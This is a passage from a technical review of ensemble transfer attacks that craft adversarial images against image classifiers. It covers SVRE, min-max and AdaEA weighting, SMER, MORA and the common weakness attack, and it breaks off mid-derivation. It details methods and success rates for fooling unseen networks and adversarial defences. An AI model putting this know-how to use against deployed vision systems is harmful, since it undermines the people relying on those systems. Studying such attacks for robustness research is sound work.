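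Two details of the printed algorithm don't match the theory. It divides the ensemble gradient by $K$ even though the objectives it refers to are already averages, which would make $g^{\text{ens}}_t$ too small. The estimate is also unbiased only if $g^{\text{ens}}_t$ is the mean of the surrogates' loss gradients, and averaging logits, as the plain baseline in the experiments does, gives a different gradient. The arithmetic below assumes the mean of the loss gradients.

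### Gains over the plain ensemble

The experiments used 1,000 images and the usual perturbation cap of 16/255. To attack ordinary models, Xiong and colleagues held out each of Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-101 in turn and crafted adversarial images on the other three. They used all four to attack three adversarially trained networks and nine other defences, including the three best from the 2017 competition and methods that compress or clean the image first. The plain ensemble averaged logits, and the SVRE figures are means of five runs with different random seeds.

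The table gives average success rates in percent, with the plain ensemble first and SVRE second. TIM smooths the gradient to fit slightly shifted copies of the image, DIM randomly resizes and pads the image, and SI adds copies at different brightness scales.

| Base attack | Held-out ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks | Nine other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.8 → 79.0 | 22.4 → 34.0 | 29.4 → 40.4 |
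| MI-FGSM | 84.1 → 93.6 | 44.0 → 54.2 | 48.8 → 56.0 |
| TIM | 86.0 → 91.3 | 67.1 → 84.4 | 64.2 → 77.4 |
| TI-DIM | 93.3 → 96.1 | 83.1 → 93.0 | 77.0 → 86.1 |
| SI-TI-DIM | 97.1 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 97.4 | 89.8 → 93.6 |

SVRE adds 7 to 10 points to MI-FGSM, a larger gain than averaging logits had over averaging probabilities or losses in the test by Dong and colleagues. The gain varies a lot between defences, with 13 points against JPEG compression and 1 point against a network trained to purify images. The large improvement on I-FGSM overstates the effect of reducing variance, because the SVRE version of that attack accumulates gradients in its inner loop, while plain I-FGSM has no momentum.

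SVRE reached about the same average loss on the surrogates as the plain ensemble, but a clearly higher loss on the unseen networks. Its extra success on those networks therefore doesn't come from a stronger attack on the surrogates.

Other teams found smaller gains from SVRE, and sometimes lower success rates. In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) crafted images on an ensemble of two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. With MI-FGSM, SVRE raised average success on convolutional victims from 81.8% to 85.4% but lowered it on transformers from 78.5% to 74.8%. With I-FGSM, it lowered success on transformers by 6.5 points. With TIM and TI-DIM, it beat the plain ensemble on both kinds of victim. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, SVRE performed about as well as plain averaging.

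Tang and colleagues attribute the worse results to SVRE's attempt to suppress differences between surrogates. SVRE also does not normalise the gradients in either of its momentum buffers, so a surrogate with larger gradients has more influence on the update direction. If the convolutional surrogates had the larger gradients, that alone could explain why the attack improved on one kind of victim and got worse on the other.

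### Nine times as many gradients

With four surrogates, the plain ensemble computes four gradients per iteration. SVRE computes those four and then two more in each of its 16 inner steps, for a total of 36. Over ten iterations, SVRE computes 360 gradients per image and the plain ensemble computes 40. The ratio is nine for any number of surrogates $K$, because the number of inner steps $M$ is four times $K$.

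An attacker who averages losses could reduce the number of gradients per iteration from 36 to 20 by storing each surrogate's gradient at the snapshot. Computing the ensemble gradient already produces these gradients, so storing them would save one of the two gradients in every inner step.

The attacks in the table ran for the same number of outer iterations but used different amounts of computation. In a separate check for MI-FGSM, Xiong and colleagues used extra gradients to run the plain ensemble for more iterations. Its success rate on unseen networks gradually fell as the gradient count grew, and at 360 gradients it was still far below SVRE's. So extra computation alone doesn't explain SVRE's gain.

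But taking more steps on the same four surrogates is a poor use of extra gradients, since it lets the attack overfit further. Yang and colleagues tested some alternatives on eight victims: two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defences. All the attacks in this table averaged logits, except SVRE, whose inner steps use one surrogate at a time.

| Attack | Average success (%) | Gradients per step, relative to the plain ensemble |
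|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on four fixed surrogates | 72.6 | 1 |
| SVRE with MI-FGSM | 79.8 | 9 |
| Variance tuning on four fixed surrogates | 85.9 | about 21 |
| MI-FGSM on four surrogates, redrawn from 20 at each step | 88.4 | 1 |
| MI-FGSM on all 20 surrogates | 93.2 | 5 |

The gradient count for SVRE follows from its algorithm with four surrogates, and the count for variance tuning follows from its 20 extra samples per step. An attacker who can download 20 networks does better by using them in rotation than by running SVRE on four of them, without computing more gradients. SVRE may still be worth the extra gradients for an attacker who has only four surrogates.

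The extra gradients look less useful in targeted attacks. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) compared SVRE with methods that make new surrogates from existing ones, for example by removing some of a network's weaker connections. SVRE did worse than these methods on one adversarially trained network and one transformer when all used the same number of gradient calculations. Tang and colleagues found that, with TI-DIM as the base attack, SVRE raised targeted success on three adversarially trained networks from the plain ensemble's 2.3% to 5.1%.

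### Does lower variance cause the gain?

Xiong and colleagues use "variance" to mean both sampling noise and the differences between surrogate networks. SVRG reduces the noise that comes from drawing one example instead of using all of them. A plain ensemble uses every surrogate at every step, so it has no such noise. SVRE introduces random draws and then corrects for them, but the differences between the four networks stay as large as before, and so does the gap between their average gradient and the gradient of an unseen fifth network.

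SVRG also loses its main advantage here. It computes two gradients per inner step, far fewer than a full pass over thousands of training examples. But with four surrogates, a full pass at the inner image takes only four gradients and has no sampling noise.

Much of the correction disappears before it reaches the real image. With $\mu_2 = 1$, the inner sum that the outer step receives is

$$\tilde{G}_M = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \nabla_x J_{k_m}(\tilde{x}_m, y) \;-\; \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \nabla_x J_{k_m}(x^{*}_t, y) \;+\; M g^{\text{ens}}_t,$$

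where $k_m$ is the surrogate drawn at inner step $m$. If the 16 draws happen to pick each of the four surrogates four times, the last two terms cancel exactly. What remains is the sum of the single surrogates' gradients along the inner path, with no correction. The correction then matters only through the path that the inner image took. With unequal draws it also compensates for the surrogates that the attack picked too often, something that drawing each surrogate equally often would do for free.

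The correction might add noise, because it works only if a surrogate's gradient at the inner image still resembles its gradient at the snapshot. Suppose that different surrogates' gradients are perpendicular and all have length 1, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between one surrogate's gradients at those two points. The correction then multiplies the mean squared error of a single draw by $2(1-\rho)$, so it helps only if $\rho$ is above 0.5.

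Yang and colleagues used the same three surrogates throughout an attack and found that the averaged gradients at two successive steps had a cosine similarity of only 0.0023. Each step changed pixel values by 1.6, the same as SVRE's inner steps. If SVRE's surrogates behave in the same way, the correction nearly doubles the squared error from the second inner step on. In the worked example, if A's gradient at the inner image had changed to (−1, 2, −3), the corrected gradient would be (−4, 4, −3), which is much longer than A's gradient at either point.

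Xiong and colleagues did not report results for SVRE without the correction term, which would test this directly. The closest substitute is SMER, an attack by Tang and colleagues. It keeps the inner loop of 16 steps on single surrogates but has no ensemble gradient and no correction. It visits each surrogate equally often in random order and normalises each gradient. On the three adversarially trained networks, with MI-FGSM, SMER succeeded on 62.1% of images, against 54.2% for SVRE and 44.0% for the plain ensemble. SMER computes 16 gradients with respect to the image per iteration, compared with 36 for SVRE, but it also runs all the surrogates forward at every inner step.

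SMER doesn't isolate the effect of the inner loop either, because it also adjusts the surrogates' weights during the attack, and the published ablation doesn't include the inner loop without those adjustments. Tang and colleagues probably copied their figures for SVRE and the plain ensemble from Xiong and colleagues instead of running the attacks again, since the figures match to the decimal.

Other results also suggest that low variance is not the cause. Tang and colleagues measured how far each method's update was from the ensemble's average gradient, and for SVRE the difference kept growing during the attack. Drawing a new set of four surrogates from 20 at every step, as in the table, makes the gradient vary more between steps, yet the resulting attack transferred better than SVRE.

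The inner loop is the more likely source of the gain. Its 16 steps of 1.6 can move a pixel value by up to 25.6, past the cap of 16, so each inner loop can run a complete serial attack from the current image. The outer step then moves the image by 1.6 in a direction based on the summed gradients from 16 different points along the path, so it depends less on the quirks of any one point. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks Through Variance Tuning* (2021) had already improved transfer by using gradients from points around the image, even with a single surrogate.

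The ablations are consistent with this reading. Xiong and colleagues varied the number of inner steps $M$ from 0 to 32 and found that success on the adversarially trained networks peaked at about 16. They attribute the decline on either side to overfitting. They also varied the inner step size from 0.1 to 25.6, doubling it each time. The best value differed between base attacks, but they used 1.6 for all of them, so the gains in the main table are probably somewhat below what a tuned SVRE would reach. Both settings affect the inner loop's lookahead distance as well as its noise, so neither ablation separates the two explanations.

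## Fixed weights against adaptive weights

Most of the attacks so far give every surrogate the same weight. TsAIL instead set its competition weights by hand, based on a guess about which networks the defenders would use. An attacker who can query the victim can test weights against it, as Cai and colleagues do. Without queries, the attacker has to compute adaptive weights from the surrogates, usually again at every step. To do this, the attacker needs a signal that predicts which surrogates resemble the unseen victim.

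The earlier arithmetic on perpendicular gradients shows how much good weights could gain. Suppose the surrogates' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and surrogate $k$'s gradient has a cosine of $c_k$ with the victim's. The weighted sum of the gradients then has a cosine of

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}}$$

with the victim's gradient. This is largest when each weight is proportional to $c_k$. If all four surrogates have a cosine of 0.02, equal weights are best and give 0.04, while putting 0.7 on one surrogate and 0.1 on each of the others gives only 0.028. If one surrogate is twice as close to the victim as the other three, at 0.04, equal weights give 0.050 and the ideal weights 0.053. Doubling the weight of one of the other three by mistake gives 0.045.

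When the surrogates already contribute equally, perfect weights improve the attack only a little, and wrongly guessed weights weaken it by slightly more. Weighting can help much more when the surrogates contribute unequally to begin with, for example because one network's logits are larger than another's.

### More weight on the hardest surrogate

In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give the most weight to the surrogate that is currently hardest to fool. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2021 as *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*.

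Let $F_k(x^{*})$ be the lead of the true label's logit over its strongest rival in surrogate $k$, with a floor at −50. $F_k$ is positive while the surrogate is right and negative once it is wrong, so an untargeted attack tries to lower it. The attacker solves

$$\min_{x^{*}} \max_{w} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(x^{*}) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2,$$

where $x^{*}$ stays within the cap and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Without the last term, the inner maximum always puts the whole weight on the surrogate with the largest $F_k$, and the attack lowers the worst of the $K$ losses. If that worst loss is below zero, every surrogate is wrong, a guarantee that a low average cannot give. But the weight can then jump from one surrogate to another between steps, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues say makes the procedure unstable and less general. The last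 term pulls the weights back towards $1/K$. A very large $\gamma$ gives equal weights, and $\gamma = 0$ gives the pure worst case.

Min-max weighting concentrates on the network with the smallest loss. The opposite rule, maximising only the largest cross-entropy loss, worked badly in *Strength in Numbers*.

The attack alternates between the image and the weights. It takes one gradient step on the image with the current weights, recomputes the losses, and then takes one step on the weights:

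$$b_k = w_k + \alpha_w \Big[F_k(x^{*}) - \gamma\Big(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\Big], \qquad w_k \leftarrow \max(0,\; b_k - \theta).$$

Here $\alpha_w$ is the step size for the weights, and $\theta$ makes the new weights sum to 1. For example, with four equally weighted surrogates, losses of 7, 3, 0 and −2, and the step size of 1/50 from one of the experiments, the $b_k$ are 0.39, 0.31, 0.25 and 0.21. These sum to 1.16, so $\theta$ is 0.04 and the new weights are 0.35, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.17. The update adds almost no computation, because the attack needs the same forward passes for its next gradient.

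The penalty is weak compared with typical differences between logits. In the same experiment $\gamma$ was 3, so if one surrogate's loss stayed at least 3 above every other, the weights would end up entirely on that surrogate. The weights also depend on logit scale. Doubling a network's logits doubles its $F_k$, so the network gets extra weight while it is right and loses weight once it is wrong, although its predicted labels don't change.

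Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each attack ran for 50 steps against four networks, and they counted an image as a success only if it fooled all four. The table shows their results for the per-pixel cap, in percent. The mean success rate over the four networks is calculated from their accuracy figures.

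| Images and networks | Cap (of 255) | All four fooled, equal weights | All four fooled, min-max | Mean per network, equal weights | Mean per network, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four small networks | 51 | 48.2 | 90.2 | 80.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10, four small networks | 13 | 73.3 | 84.4 | 92.2 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, one small and three larger networks | 8 | 70.5 | 81.2 | 91.9 | 94.0 |

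The gain on digits came from the two networks that the equal-weight attack fooled least often. Adaptive weights cut their accuracy under attack from 41% and 35% to 7% and 6%, while accuracy on the two easier networks rose by about one point. The weight of one hard network climbed to 0.45, then settled near 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the adaptive attack fooled all four networks at once about 11 points more often, but the mean success rate rose by only two or three points. The paper's headline improvements of 40.79% and 17.48% are relative increases, not percentage points, averaged over several measures of the change to the image.

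All of these rates were measured on the four networks used in the attack, so they don't show whether min-max weights help transfer to an unseen victim. Another experiment in the same paper gives one reason to doubt that they do. It applied the objective to groups of images, looking for a single change that fools one network on every image in the group. With groups of five digits and a network called LeNet, min-max weights raised the share of groups that succeeded completely from 19.2% to 25.8%, but lowered the share of individual images that succeeded from 51.8% to 42.8%. If the worst case also improved at the average's expense across surrogates, min-max weights could make the attack weaker against a victim that resembles the easily fooled ones.

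*Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) applies min-max weighting when the attacker can see the networks' outputs but can't compute gradients. It assigns a weight to each pair of network and image class, and searches for one change that works on all the images. That change succeeded on around 80% of images for each pair. Here too, the attack sets the weights using the networks it targets.

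### More weight on the surrogate that fools the others

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) introduce AdaEA in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. The attack tests how well a step computed on one surrogate works on the others, and gives more weight to surrogates whose steps transfer better.

At each iteration the attack computes the gradient $g_i$ of every surrogate's loss and makes a trial image for each by taking one sign step along $g_i$. It then runs all the surrogates on all the trial images. Let

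$$s_{k,i} = J_k\big(x^{*} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i),\, y\big)$$

be surrogate $k$'s loss on the trial image from surrogate $i$. The score of surrogate $i$ and its weight are

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}.$$

Each ratio compares the damage that surrogate $i$'s step does to surrogate $k$ with the damage that $k$'s own step does. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10, so a surrogate whose average ratio is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its weight. If four surrogates have average ratios of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, their weights are 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16. AdaEA applies these weights to the logits. With four surrogates, each iteration needs 16 additional forward passes for the scoring, and the gradient of the weighted ensemble in addition to the four individual gradients.

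Dividing by $s_{k,k}$ makes the score independent of the scale of surrogate $k$'s loss, whereas min-max weights depend on that scale. This matters when the surrogates share no classes. Image encoders, for example, output features instead of class scores, and two encoders may produce feature lists of different lengths and meanings. With no common logits or probabilities to average, an attacker can only average losses, such as the drop in similarity between the features of the altered image and those of the original. Both rules need only one loss per surrogate and could work there, but min-max weighting would first need the losses on a common scale.

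The ratio becomes less informative late in an attack. Once surrogate $k$ is thoroughly fooled, its loss is high on every trial image, and one more small step barely changes it. Its ratios are then all close to 1 and hardly distinguish between the other surrogates.

The score can also favour a majority of similar surrogates. If three of four surrogates are similar convolutional networks, steps computed on one should also fool the other two, and the fourth could get a low weight just because it is different. A victim that resembles the fourth would then be harder to fool.

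### Leaving out pixels where the gradients conflict

AdaEA has a second part, the disparity-reduced filter. At each pixel $p$, surrogate $i$'s gradient has three values, one per colour, which form a short vector $g_i(p)$. The filter averages the cosine between these vectors over all pairs of surrogates and removes the pixel from the step if the average is too low:

$$d(p) = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos\big(g_i(p),\, g_k(p)\big), \qquad B(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d(p) \le \eta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

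The attack multiplies the ensemble gradient by $B$ before taking its sign. Without momentum, a pixel with $B(p) = 0$ keeps its current value for that step. Chen and colleagues set $\eta$ to −0.3.

The effect of this threshold depends heavily on the number of surrogates. The squared length of the sum of $K$ unit vectors is $K + K(K-1)\,d$, which can't be negative, so $d$ can't fall below $-1/(K-1)$. This lower limit is −1 for two surrogates, −0.5 for three, −0.33 for four and −0.25 for five. The limit for five is above the threshold, so with five or more surrogates the filter never removes a pixel. If the colour vectors pointed in random directions, the filter would remove about 35% of the pixels with two surrogates, 22% with three and 3.5% with four.

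The share with four surrogates could be much higher in practice. If the three colour values at a pixel tend to rise and fall together, each surrogate effectively pushes the whole pixel lighter or darker. Four surrogates pushing at random split two against two in 3 cases out of 8, and only an even split takes $d$ below −0.3. The filter then removes exactly the pixels that a serial attack would return to their starting values by the end of a round.

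### What AdaEA gained

The main experiments used two convolutional surrogates, ResNet-18 and Inception v3, and two small vision transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T. The attack was I-FGSM with 20 steps of size 2 and a perturbation cap of 8, half the usual cap. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged from the individual results for four convolutional and four transformer victims.

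| Images | Convolutional, equal weights | Convolutional, AdaEA | Transformers, equal weights | Transformers, AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 23.9 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.4 | 66.5 | 64.1 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet | 54.0 | 55.0 | 38.7 | 43.7 |

Over all eight victims, the gain was 18.5 points on CIFAR-10, 7.3 on CIFAR-100 and only 3.0 on ImageNet, which most other studies of fusion use. On all three datasets, AdaEA helped more against transformers than against convolutional networks.

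On CIFAR-10 the gain also shrank with a stronger base attack, from 17.7 points with MI-FGSM to 7.9 with DIM. In the same tests SVRE did far worse than equal weights, by 14 points with MI-FGSM. The comparison is probably unfair to SVRE, because Chen and colleagues set its inner loop to 4 steps, whereas Xiong and colleagues used 16 for four surrogates.

Neither weighting worked well against adversarially trained victims. With every base attack, AdaEA and the plain ensemble both had average success rates under 2.5% on three such networks. Against six defences that alter the input or randomise the prediction, AdaEA's success rate was 5 to 8 points higher than the plain ensemble's.

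Chen and colleagues then switched the two parts of AdaEA on and off. These are success rates in percent on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 29.96 | 23.94 | 27.29 |
| Adaptive weights only | 39.48 | 40.18 | 39.79 |
| Filter only | 38.31 | 47.57 | 42.42 |
| Both | 40.85 | 49.69 | 44.78 |

The paper reports a total gain of 22.4 points, but its own figures give 17.5. The adaptive weights add 12.5 points to the plain ensemble, but only 2.4 to an ensemble that already has the filter. The two gains therefore largely overlap, and the filter, which is simpler and keeps all weights equal, gives the larger one.

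The filter surprisingly doubled the success rate against transformers, even though it adds no information and leaves the balance between surrogates unchanged at every pixel it keeps. One possible reason is that at pixels where the surrogates' gradients cancel out, the sign of the averaged gradient depends mainly on whichever surrogate has the largest gradient. Removing those pixels would reduce that surrogate's influence. The adaptive weights could reduce the same influence directly, which would explain why the gains from the filter and the weights overlap.

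The results also depend on the choice of surrogates. This table, again for CIFAR-10, gives average success rates in percent over three convolutional and three transformer victims.

| Surrogates | Convolutional, equal weights | Convolutional, AdaEA | Transformers, equal weights | Transformers, AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, DeiT-T | 9.5 | 22.3 | 6.6 | 30.1 |
| Three convolutional | 50.9 | 56.8 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
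| Three transformers | 36.7 | 36.5 | 69.8 | 72.7 |
| Two of each | 31.6 | 42.9 | 24.4 | 51.0 |
| Three convolutional, one transformer | 57.3 | 63.8 | 22.5 | 30.6 |
| One convolutional, three transformers | 43.8 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 72.8 |

AdaEA gained least when all the surrogates were of one kind and most when the set was evenly mixed, which fits the idea that it mainly corrects an imbalance between different kinds of network. With three convolutional surrogates and one transformer, it still raised success on transformer victims by 8 points, so the feared bias towards the majority did not reduce success there.

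The set in the last row is the "two of each" set with Inception v3 replaced by another transformer, Swin-T. With equal weights, this swap raised success by 12 points on convolutional victims and 30 on transformers, slightly more than AdaEA gained on the original set. But most of the rise on transformers came from one of the three victims, Swin-S, which is a larger version of the new surrogate. On the other two, AdaEA with the original surrogates did better than equal weights with the new ones.

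### Weights from reinforcement learning

AdaEA and min-max weighting both compute their weights with a formula chosen in advance. SMER (Tang et al.) instead learns its weights by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to a higher reward. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) groups SMER with AdaEA because both adjust the weights during the attack according to how much each surrogate contributes.

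Tang and colleagues argue that most ensemble attacks lose useful variety when they merge the surrogates' perturbations, and that this variety helps most when the victim model is unlike the surrogates. Their attack, SMER, therefore has each surrogate change the image in turn, and uses weights only to adjust how much each turn counts.

SMER's lead of 18 points over the plain ensemble on adversarially trained networks is larger than AdaEA's gain on ImageNet. But the published ablation does not include the inner loop with fixed weights, so it is unclear how many of those points come from learning the weights.

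Learned weights also can't make up for a poor set of surrogates. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) tested SMER with several sets. With a set that included the convolutional network BiT-101, SMER fooled nine vision transformers on about 10% of images on average and eight convolutional networks on 33.9%. With a set that included Swin-T, the averages were 41.0% and 39.4%. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues likewise found that ensemble attacks perform consistently well on convolutional victims but vary more on transformers.

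### How adaptive weights can overfit

Adaptive weights can overfit to the surrogates, just as the image can, because they are set using the same networks. But there are only a handful of weights, compared with hundreds of thousands of colour values in an image, so the greater danger is that the weights concentrate the attack on fewer networks.

$1/\sum_k w_k^2$ measures how concentrated the weights are. It equals $K$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single surrogate has all the weight. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 1.9, so the attack on four surrogates has roughly the variety of an equally weighted attack on two. One term in the bound of Yao and colleagues shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the weights are fixed in advance, the natural counterpart of this term is $\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$, which is 0.50 for four equal weights and 0.72 for the weights above. This reasoning does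 not cover weights that depend on the surrogates' own losses, which could be worse.

Where adaptive weights concentrate depends on the signal used to set them. Min-max weights move towards the hardest surrogate, which may be hard to fool for reasons that don't apply to any victim, such as unusual training. A rule that chose weights to maximize the weighted loss would instead put all the weight for each image on the surrogate that the attack has already fooled most thoroughly, so the weighted loss could rise without the attack fooling any more models. Such a rule needs a penalty for uneven weights, like the one in the min-max objective, or a reward that measures success on the other surrogates.

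AdaEA's score comes closest to such a test, since it measures how well each surrogate's step works on the other surrogates. However, the attack is still optimising its image against those surrogates. A stricter test would keep one surrogate out of the attack and use it only to choose the weights, but the attack would then have one fewer surrogate.

The settings of an adaptive rule can overfit too. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ and $\eta$ by measuring success on the black-box victims, which a real attacker couldn't do, and used only ResNet-18 and ViT-T as surrogates. A larger $\beta$ raised success on transformers and lowered it on convolutional networks, so the best value depended on the mix of victims. A larger $\eta$ brought large gains on transformers and a small drop on convolutional networks. A threshold chosen with two surrogates also behaves quite differently with four. Equal weights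 have no such settings, so part of AdaEA's lead may come from tuning that the plain ensemble didn't get.

### When the ensemble is the victim

The problem changes if the attacker wants to fool the ensemble itself. Some defences average the outputs of several networks and train the networks so that an attack on one transfers poorly to the others. An evaluator who has full access to such a defence can see its output, and so can measure how much each network affects it.

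*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) weights each network by how much it affects the ensemble's output. Let $m_k$ be the lead of the true label over its strongest rival in network $k$, and $m_E$ the same lead in the combined output. The weight of network $k$ is the rate at which $m_E$ changes with $m_k$, or zero if network $k$ is already wrong. If the defence averages logits, all the networks that are still right get the same weight. If it averages probabilities and there are two classes, the weight is proportional to $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the true label. This expression is about 0.02 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. The implicit weights in an attack on averaged probabilities follow the same pattern. MORA mixes the reweighted logits with the ensemble's own output and lowers the true label's lead in the mixture.

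The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three such defences on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a cap of about 2.5. Each defence uses eight networks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. PGD is I-FGSM started from a random point and applied to the ensemble's output, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Defence | Networks combined by | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
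| ADP | Probabilities | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ADP | Logits | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GAL | Probabilities | 53.4 | 37.5 | 28.7 |
| GAL | Logits | 53.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Dverge | Probabilities | 59.1 | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Dverge | Logits | 61.0 | 60.5 | 60.5 |

MORA used 500 steps per image and AutoAttack up to 4,900. MORA did better than AutoAttack only when the defence averaged probabilities. The two were about equal when the defence averaged logits, where the weights only drop networks that are already fooled. When Yu and colleagues ran MORA without the weights, it progressed faster at first but improved little after about ten steps, so the reweighting mattered mostly for the difficult images. Other differences from PGD, such as momentum and a changing step size, also contributed to the gaps in the table.

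Switching off fooled networks helps here because the attack only needs to make the combined output wrong. MORA could fool some of these eight-network defences with just two networks wrong when the defence averaged logits, or three when it averaged probabilities. An attacker who wants transfer needs to fool an unseen network instead. If an image fools the average while most surrogates still classify it correctly, it exploits a weakness of that particular combination, which an unseen network is unlikely to share.

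## Common weakness attacks: flat regions close to every surrogate's optimum

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the common weakness attack (CWA) in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. It searches for a point where the surrogates' loss surfaces are flat and which is also close to the best adversarial image for each surrogate separately. They call such a point a common weakness. Adaptive weighting, by contrast, changes how much each surrogate counts at a step.

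### A bound with two factors

Chen and colleagues minimise a loss instead of maximising one, so their formulas use $L_k(x) = -J_k(x,y)$, which is low when classifier $k$ is badly wrong. Let $o_k$ be the local minimum of $L_k$ nearest to the adversarial image $x^{*}$. Let $H_k$ be the Hessian at that point, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so close to $o_k$

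$$L_k(x^{*}) \approx L_k(o_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x^{*} - o_k)^{\top} H_k\,(x^{*} - o_k).$$

The second term is what the attacker loses by not being at classifier $k$'s own optimum. In one dimension, with a curvature of 2 and a distance of 3 from that optimum, it is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9. Halving the curvature halves the term, and halving the distance divides it by four.

An attacker who wants transfer needs a low average of $L_k$ over all the classifiers that might be the victim. Chen and colleagues leave the first term alone. They cite results that local minima in neural networks are nearly as low as the global one, although those results concern the weights of a network in training, not the pixels of an image. For the second term they prove that

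$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^{*}-o_k)^{\top} H_k (x^{*}-o_k)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H_k\rVert_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x^{*}-o_k\rVert_2^2\big],$$

where $\lVert H_k\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_k$. A common weakness is a point where both factors are small. The definition sets no threshold, so one point can only be more or less of a common weakness than another.

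### What the bound assumes

Replacing the average of a product by a product of averages requires that curvature and squared distance be uncorrelated across classifiers. Suppose one classifier has a curvature of 10 and a squared distance of 10, and another has 1 and 1. The average product is 50.5, but the product of the averages is 30.25, so the bound fails. This case is probably uncommon. Near a minimum, the distance is roughly the gradient divided by the curvature, so among classifiers with similar gradients, the one with higher curvature tends to be closer to its minimum. The bound is then looser but still holds.

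The expansion also requires a nearby point where the gradient is zero. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so $L_k$ has no lower limit, and the best image within the cap for a single network will often lie on the edge of the allowed range. The gradient there need not be zero, and if it isn't, the formula is missing a first-order term.

Finally, the averages are taken over all possible victims, but the attacker can measure only the surrogates. Chen and colleagues assume that the optima of all classifiers are normally distributed around a common centre, so if the surrogates' optima are close together, the victims' probably are too. With six surrogates, though, their statistical test at the 5% level can show that one spread is larger than another only if its average squared distance is about five times as large.

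### A step backwards before the gradient

To find flat regions, Chen and colleagues adapt sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for training networks that generalise better. The attack first moves the image a small distance in the wrong direction, towards a higher $L$:

$$x^{r}_t = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x^{*}_t + r \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{*}_t)) \,\}.$$

It then computes the gradient at $x^{r}_t$ and steps forward from there. Here $L$ is the loss on the surrogates' averaged logits, so all surrogates share one backward step.

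To see why this favours flat regions, expand the loss at the shifted image. A step of $r$ per pixel value along the sign of the gradient raises the loss by about $r$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values:

$$L(x^{r}_t) \approx L(x^{*}_t) + r\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x^{*}_t)\rVert_1.$$

Lowering the left-hand side therefore lowers both the loss and its steepness around the image. If the image sits in a narrow minimum, the backward step moves it up the side, where the loss is still high, so the low loss at the bottom has little effect on the value being minimized.

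### Short steps on each surrogate in turn

The second factor, the distance to each surrogate's optimum, is hard to lower directly because the attacker doesn't know where the optima are. Chen and colleagues bound it with the gradients. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of $L_k$ at the current image. The distance to $o_k$ is approximately the length of $H_k^{-1} g_k$, and if the image is at the optimum of the whole ensemble, the gradients sum to zero. It follows that

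$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \lVert x^{*}-o_k\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2M}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{j<k} g_k \cdot g_j, \qquad M = \max_k \lVert H_k^{-1}\rVert_F^2.$$

They read this as a reason to maximise the dot products between the surrogates' gradients.

The cosine similarity encourager (CSE) does this without computing any second derivatives. It borrows a procedure from Nichol, Achiam and Schulman's work on meta-learning, which trains a network so that it can quickly learn new tasks. Starting from the current image, the attack takes one step on each surrogate in turn, with each gradient scaled to length 1:

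$$x^{k}_t = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{\, x^{k-1}_t - \beta\, \frac{\nabla_x L_k(x^{k-1}_t)}{\lVert \nabla_x L_k(x^{k-1}_t)\rVert_2} \,\Big\}.$$

The two-surrogate case without the scaling shows the mechanism. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of surrogates A and B at the starting image. If A goes first, the image moves by $-\beta a$. The gradient of B at the new point is then approximately $b - \beta H_B a$, so the total movement is

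$$-\beta(a+b) + \beta^2 H_B\, a.$$

If B goes first, the last term is $\beta^2 H_A b$ instead. Over a random order the average is

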